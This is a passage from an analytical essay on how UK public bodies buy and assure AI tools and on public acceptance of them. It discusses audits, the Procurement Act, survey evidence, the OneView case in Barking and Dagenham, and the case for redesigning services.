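Some critics think buyers should not be doing a regulator's job. The University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI* argues that public buyers lack digital skills and have a conflict of interest, because they want to use the tools whose risks they are supposed to control. A commentary published by the Open Contracting Partnership (2024) adds that methods for auditing AI are unsettled, so a buyer who can't judge the tool may not be able to judge the audit either. This is a serious objection to relying on certificates from private auditors, and it calls for outside oversight. The institute moved in that direction in July 2026, when it proposed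 a dedicated regulator with powers to set conditions on the release of models and to compel developers to give access to them, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

### Would more checks slow adoption?

Others think public buying is already too slow. The government's AI action plan called for "fast light-touch procurement" for pilots, as Sanchez-Graells notes in *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining Procurement for the AI Era* recommends that buyers and companies develop tools together and adapt as the technology changes. Defence has gone furthest. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, the Ministry of Defence opened a three-month procurement route for AI and other software in April 2026, compared with a previous average of 6.5 years.

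Checks can also favour large suppliers. A £30,000 audit would take 30% of the revenue from a £100,000 contract but only 1% from a £3 million one. Used alone, a common minimum standard could therefore increase market capture, though Machirori and Studman suggest it would reduce capture because every supplier would face the same scrutiny.

The better reply to the critics is that shared assurance could replace duplicated work. A small firm that sells to 20 councils may have to complete 20 questionnaires and 20 pilots. One audit that all 20 accepted could cost it less. An article in Computer Weekly makes a similar case for shared specifications and evaluation methods, which would help suppliers see what good work looks like and compete on it. The savings depend largely on whether councils would drop their own checks, because if they kept them all, the critics would be right about the burden.

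A council can also apply light checks to a short pilot and strict ones to a full contract, provided the pilot does not commit it to buying. Otherwise the council would have to buy before it had the evidence.

### What has changed since the report

The Procurement Act gives buyers more ways to talk to suppliers early and requires more public notices. Early talks may help buyers learn what is possible before they fix a specification. Davies gave the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee figures from the data firm Tussell showing that public bodies published more than 4,500 notices of early market engagement in the Act's first six months. But he also said some parts of government were publishing fewer notices than before the Act, possibly because they were not complying or had stopped publishing voluntary ones.

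The government has also improved its AI Dynamic Purchasing System, a list of approved suppliers from which public bodies can buy. By May 2026 it listed 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). This partly addresses the complaint about narrow frameworks, but the figures don't show who wins the work, and a few large companies could still take most of the money.

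The Public Accounts Committee asked DSIT and the Cabinet Office in March 2025 for a clear strategy on AI procurement, as Digital Policy Alert's *Public Accounts Committee issued report on use of AI in government* notes. DSIT first promised to carry out this recommendation by January 2026. In its May letter, it moved the date to September and attributed its delays partly to reorganisation and a shortage of resources. DSIT also told the committee that it planned to raise digital, data and cyber staff from 5% to 10% of the civil service by 2030, which could narrow the knowledge gap in departments but would not directly help councils.

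Public confirmation that DSIT met the September date is hard to find. Its July letter to the Public Accounts Committee about the same report deals only with skills. Even an announcement that the work was complete would need checking, because the committee complained in its June *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026) that departments had marked several recommendations from another inquiry, on digital suppliers, as closed without fully implementing them.

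## Public acceptance and the redesign of services

Even when a council buys a well-tested tool on good terms, residents can refuse to share their data or social workers can ignore its output. Studman, Parker and Jones therefore argue that effective use of AI requires "public licence". In a passage quoted by Government Transformation, they warn that public bodies may find AI harder to use if they move "out of step with public comfort".

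### What public licence means

A use of AI can be legal but lack public licence (acceptance as legitimate), because the law may permit things that people would object to if they knew about them. Public licence also differs from trust, since a patient may trust her doctor and still object if the surgery passes her records to a company.

Licence also differs from popularity. People can grant licence for something they dislike, as most accept that the state may collect tax although few enjoy paying it. A popular use can also lack licence among the people it affects most. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey run with the Alan Turing Institute, 91% thought facial recognition in policing was beneficial, but 57% of the 198 Black respondents were concerned about it, compared with 39% of the public. If a minority bears most of the risk of false accusations,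 majority approval may not make the use legitimate.

Parker (2025), in *Why public legitimacy for AI in the public sector*, argues for public licence but does not say how much support, or what kind of consultation, would be enough. The idea is therefore hard to apply in advance, and critics can claim after any protest that licence must have been missing.

Parker's argument starts from principle. Public bodies decide who gets IVF and when to take a child from a parent, and people who dislike how they do it usually can't "shop around" for another justice system or welfare state. This is a good reason to hold the state to a high standard, but it doesn't show that tools without public licence fail. If anything, it suggests that they can stay in use, because benefit claimants who object to the software can't go elsewhere. Only 18% of people in the 2025 survey had heard of AI that assesses eligibility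 for benefits.

The practical case therefore depends on Parker's three other claims: people withdraw their data, professionals avoid tools they can't defend, and one scandal can stop other projects.

### The GP data opt-outs

In 2021 the NHS planned to collect data from family doctors' records in England for health planning and research. After a public backlash, three million people opted out of sharing their data, according to Parker. That is roughly one person in 20. Parker doesn't say how many had opted out before the plan, so the figure may overstate the plan's effect.

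The plan was about data rather than AI, but the same could plausibly happen with AI. If many people from one group withdrew their records, developers would have less data for making a tool accurate for that group. In the 2025 survey, 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing their data with companies to train AI. Expressing concern in a survey takes little effort, though, and far fewer people opted out in 2021. People can withdraw only where they have a right to refuse, so the case is more relevant to health research than to benefits or policing.

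### OneView and the social workers

The evidence about professionals comes from the London borough of Barking and Dagenham. Its OneView system, made by Xantura, combined council records on social care, housing, education, council tax and benefits. It produced case summaries and alerts about people it rated as likely, for example, to become homeless or to need more help from children's services. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024) draws on interviews with and observations of council staff, carried out between May and September 2020.

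Most of the frontline staff interviewed for the study did not value the summaries or alerts for children's social care. One described how awkward it was to phone a family that OneView had flagged before anything had happened: "what do we actually say to them?" Parker attributes this to a social worker, but the study identifies the speaker only as a staff member.

Apart from the question of legitimacy, staff had more ordinary complaints about the system. They could not find out how it defined its risk factors. One summary left out domestic violence, which was a key risk in that family. One alert predicted that a case social workers were preparing to close would become more serious. In another test, the technical team wanted to find 33 families that the service did not know. Staff stopped after nine because they knew all of them. The technical team insisted that the nine were correct, mainly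 because seven were no longer receiving support.

Staff may have been right to ignore the alerts. The study cites an 18-month project in which the research body What Works for Children's Social Care built prediction models with four councils. On average, the models missed four in five children at risk, and six in ten of their warnings were wrong. Suppliers replied that their systems used more data sources. Studman, Parker and Jones treat staff reluctance as an obstacle to adoption, but it protects families when a tool is inaccurate.

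The strongest support for Parker's claim is that staff in the same council found OneView useful for managing COVID-19 cases. That use had a narrow purpose and visible risk factors, and staff could describe its benefits. Legitimacy probably helped, but the study doesn't separate its effect from the effects of clarity and accuracy.

Poor design can also discourage professionals from using a tool. Barnsley's first dashboard of family data failed because its developers assumed they knew what social workers needed, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Catalyse Barnsley*. The team spent six months asking users what they needed before building a second version, which now has 1,500 users.

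Connected by Data's *Ten lessons on public sector AI from our work with education unions* (2026) describes public sector workers whose views on AI range from eager adoption to moral opposition. OneView was also an early system in a single council, whose chief executive, Fiona Taylor, says it has changed a lot since. So the study is good evidence that professionals may refuse a tool they can't explain to a family, but it is not a sound basis for estimating how often they do.

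### The A-level algorithm

In 2020, when the pandemic stopped pupils in England from sitting their A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, the government used an algorithm to assign grades. It dropped the algorithm after students protested. Allott reports that public servants told the institute the backlash had led to several other AI projects being shelved. Parker describes these as education projects.

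This is the weakest part of the case. Parker doesn't name the projects or say how many there were, and an official might find it easier to blame a public scandal than poor results or a lack of money. *Learning from cancelled systems*, by Redden and Grant, describes research that found more than 50 paused or cancelled predictive systems in public services around the world. Governments do abandon such systems, but the total doesn't show that one failure leads them to shelve other projects. Even if it does, the public loses something only if the shelved projects would have worked.

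### Do people care enough?

Parker wrote the column after someone inside government objected that AI policy is a low priority for most people. The insider doubted that people would protest over the state's use of data, and wondered whether they could understand such complex systems well enough to judge them.

Parker replies that distrust has consequences whether or not people rank AI policy highly. Parker adds that people experience politics partly through public services, so a respectful and transparent service can improve their view of institutions, at a time when mistrust has helped populist politicians. This last point is plausible, but Parker gives no example of a use of AI that changed how people vote.

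The A-level protests answer part of the objection, because the students didn't need a view on AI policy to object to their grades. But the insider is right that most uses of AI cause no protest, and low awareness is a likely reason. Officials can't treat the lack of protest as acceptance, because people who have never heard of a tool haven't accepted it.

Some strong supporters of AI adoption also want public backing. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* says Labour's growth agenda "hinges on people trusting AI-enabled services" and presents safeguards as one way to make people more comfortable.

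### What people told the institute

*License to build* (Parker, 2025), published in June, is a synthesis of the institute's research on public attitudes to AI in the public sector. It draws on four surveys of about 16,000 people in total and on qualitative studies with 400. The surveys show how common an opinion is, while the qualitative work gives more of the reasoning behind it. Parker acknowledges that the synthesis covers only the institute's own research.

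The report's main finding on public acceptance is that people judge each use of AI separately. In a 2025 survey, 86% thought AI was beneficial for assessing cancer risk from a scan, compared with 47% for assessing eligibility for welfare benefits. People on low incomes were more likely to think the concerns outweighed the benefits, even after researchers allowed for age, education and digital skills.

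People also care who makes the tools. In the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), 66% were concerned about private companies developing AI to assess benefit claims, and 42% about university researchers doing so. Participants in the qualitative studies wanted evidence that tools worked and a say for the people affected, and they feared a "two-tier society".

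Polls about AI in general give more negative results. Nesta, an innovation charity, asked 2,050 adults to choose between two views. Of these, 41% leaned towards the view that AI is "dangerous and/or unproven" and should stay out of the public sector, while 29% preferred the opposite view. The first option combines two opinions, since someone who thinks AI is unproven may still support testing it. Only 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*).

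Explaining a tool may make people more accepting of it, but the evidence is limited. After workshops on Magic Notes, the transcription tool for social workers, 74% of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks, according to TechRound's *Public don’t trust tech companies, reports find*. The article compares this with 13% before the workshops, but that was the share satisfied with the existing social care process, so the comparison can't show how much opinions of the tool changed.

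### The 62% and 72% figures on regulation

Parker writes that 62% of people in the 2023 survey were "in favour" of laws and regulations on AI, and that 72% in 2025 said these would make them more comfortable with it. Parker describes the figures differently, but both come from the same question, which asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with AI and let them choose several answers. In 2023 the relevant answer described laws that would ban some uses of technology and set rules for AI in general.

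So neither figure directly measures support for regulation. Someone could pick that answer without thinking a new law was worth its drawbacks, and a firm supporter of regulation might skip it because no law would make them comfortable with AI.

The size of the increase is also uncertain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) presents it without a caveat, but the full survey report calls such comparisons "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence". The researchers used a different panel each time and added Northern Ireland in the second survey. The share choosing appeal procedures also rose, from 59% to 65%, so people may have chosen more answers in the second survey.

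### A cancer tool that nobody can explain

Parker says the public values explanations above extra accuracy, and only 8% of people in the 2025 survey put accuracy first. A hospital might take this as a reason to reject a more accurate cancer tool that nobody can explain. Suppose an explainable tool spots 80 out of 100 patients with cancer and an opaque one spots 90, with equally few false alarms. The hospital would miss ten more cancers by choosing the explainable tool.

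The survey is a poor reason to do that, because the question was about AI decisions in general. The largest group, 37%, wanted humans to make the decisions and be able to explain them. A hospital can largely meet this preference by having a doctor decide whether to order a biopsy, with the tool as one source of advice. When asked about cancer scans specifically, 85% saw earlier detection as a benefit and 41% worried about transparency, compared with 54% who worried about transparency in welfare claims.

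Explanations help people to catch mistakes and challenge decisions. Doctors can also catch mistakes in cancer diagnosis through biopsies and later scans, and researchers can use a trial to count the cancers that each tool misses. A person wrongly refused benefits has no comparable test, so they need to know the reasons for the decision. The hospital should therefore choose the more accurate tool if it has tested it on patients like its own, keeps checking the results and tells patients that it uses AI. If the accuracy figures come only from the supplier, the hospital should wait, because an opaque tool may have learned some quirk of the scans used to train it.

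### Rethinking a service

The report's last lesson is that governments should use AI to "reimagine" public services as well as automate them. Parker wants a plan in which "AI follows rather than leads", so officials would first decide what a good service looks like and then ask whether AI could help. Starmer's rule that nobody should spend time on a task that AI can do as well doesn't address whether the task is needed, and a redesign might remove it.

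A tenant may owe a council both rent and council tax. If the council automates its existing system, software will write each department's reminders faster. If it redesigns the service, one officer could see both debts, check for unclaimed benefits and agree a single repayment plan. AI might summarise the records, or the council might find that it only needs to merge two teams.

Barking and Dagenham did something similar in 2017, before it had OneView, by combining several services behind one "front door" to deal with the causes of residents' problems. Taylor says shared case summaries, which officers can see if residents consent, now save hundreds of staff hours a month. But a joined-up service has to share more data. In 2020 some staff thought debt was too personal to bring up on a visit about schooling, and interviewees said consent forms did not explicitly mention OneView. A redesign may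 therefore need more public acceptance than simple automation does.

Parker also asks the state to plan for AI's effects on jobs, inequality, the environment, and trust in institutions and information, even where public services don't use the tools. For example, if companies replaced call centre staff with AI, more people would claim benefits and fewer would pay income tax. In the debt service, the council would have to decide what to do with any staff it no longer needed, how to help residents who are not online, and whether the gains justified the energy used.

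The risk of job losses also affects public acceptance. Ipsos (2025) found that 41% of British adults were comfortable with government automating back-office tasks to save money, but only 32% were comfortable if people might lose their jobs as a result.

The proposal is vague. The passages quoted by Say call for "meaningful engagement with the public and relevant professions" and services centred on the citizen, but they don't specify which service to start with, who would be in charge or when the work should be finished. This would make it hard to check in five years whether the government had taken the advice.

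The government's case for quick efficiency gains is easier to act on, because a department can automate one task, measure the result and stop if it fails. Redesign takes much longer, and Barnsley needed a decade to build its dashboard. Ballesteros (2025), in *Learning as infrastructure*, offers some support to each side, arguing that most governments wasted an early chance to improve services by merely turning paper forms into digital ones, but that the public sector has also suffered from being late to each new technology.

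The Government Digital Service now describes its larger AI projects as "transformational", which could mean a new kind of service or just a lot of automation. Departments can often both automate work and redesign services. A council could use AI to draft its arrears letters this year and merge its debt teams in three years, as long as it doesn't sign a five-year contract for drafting the letters.
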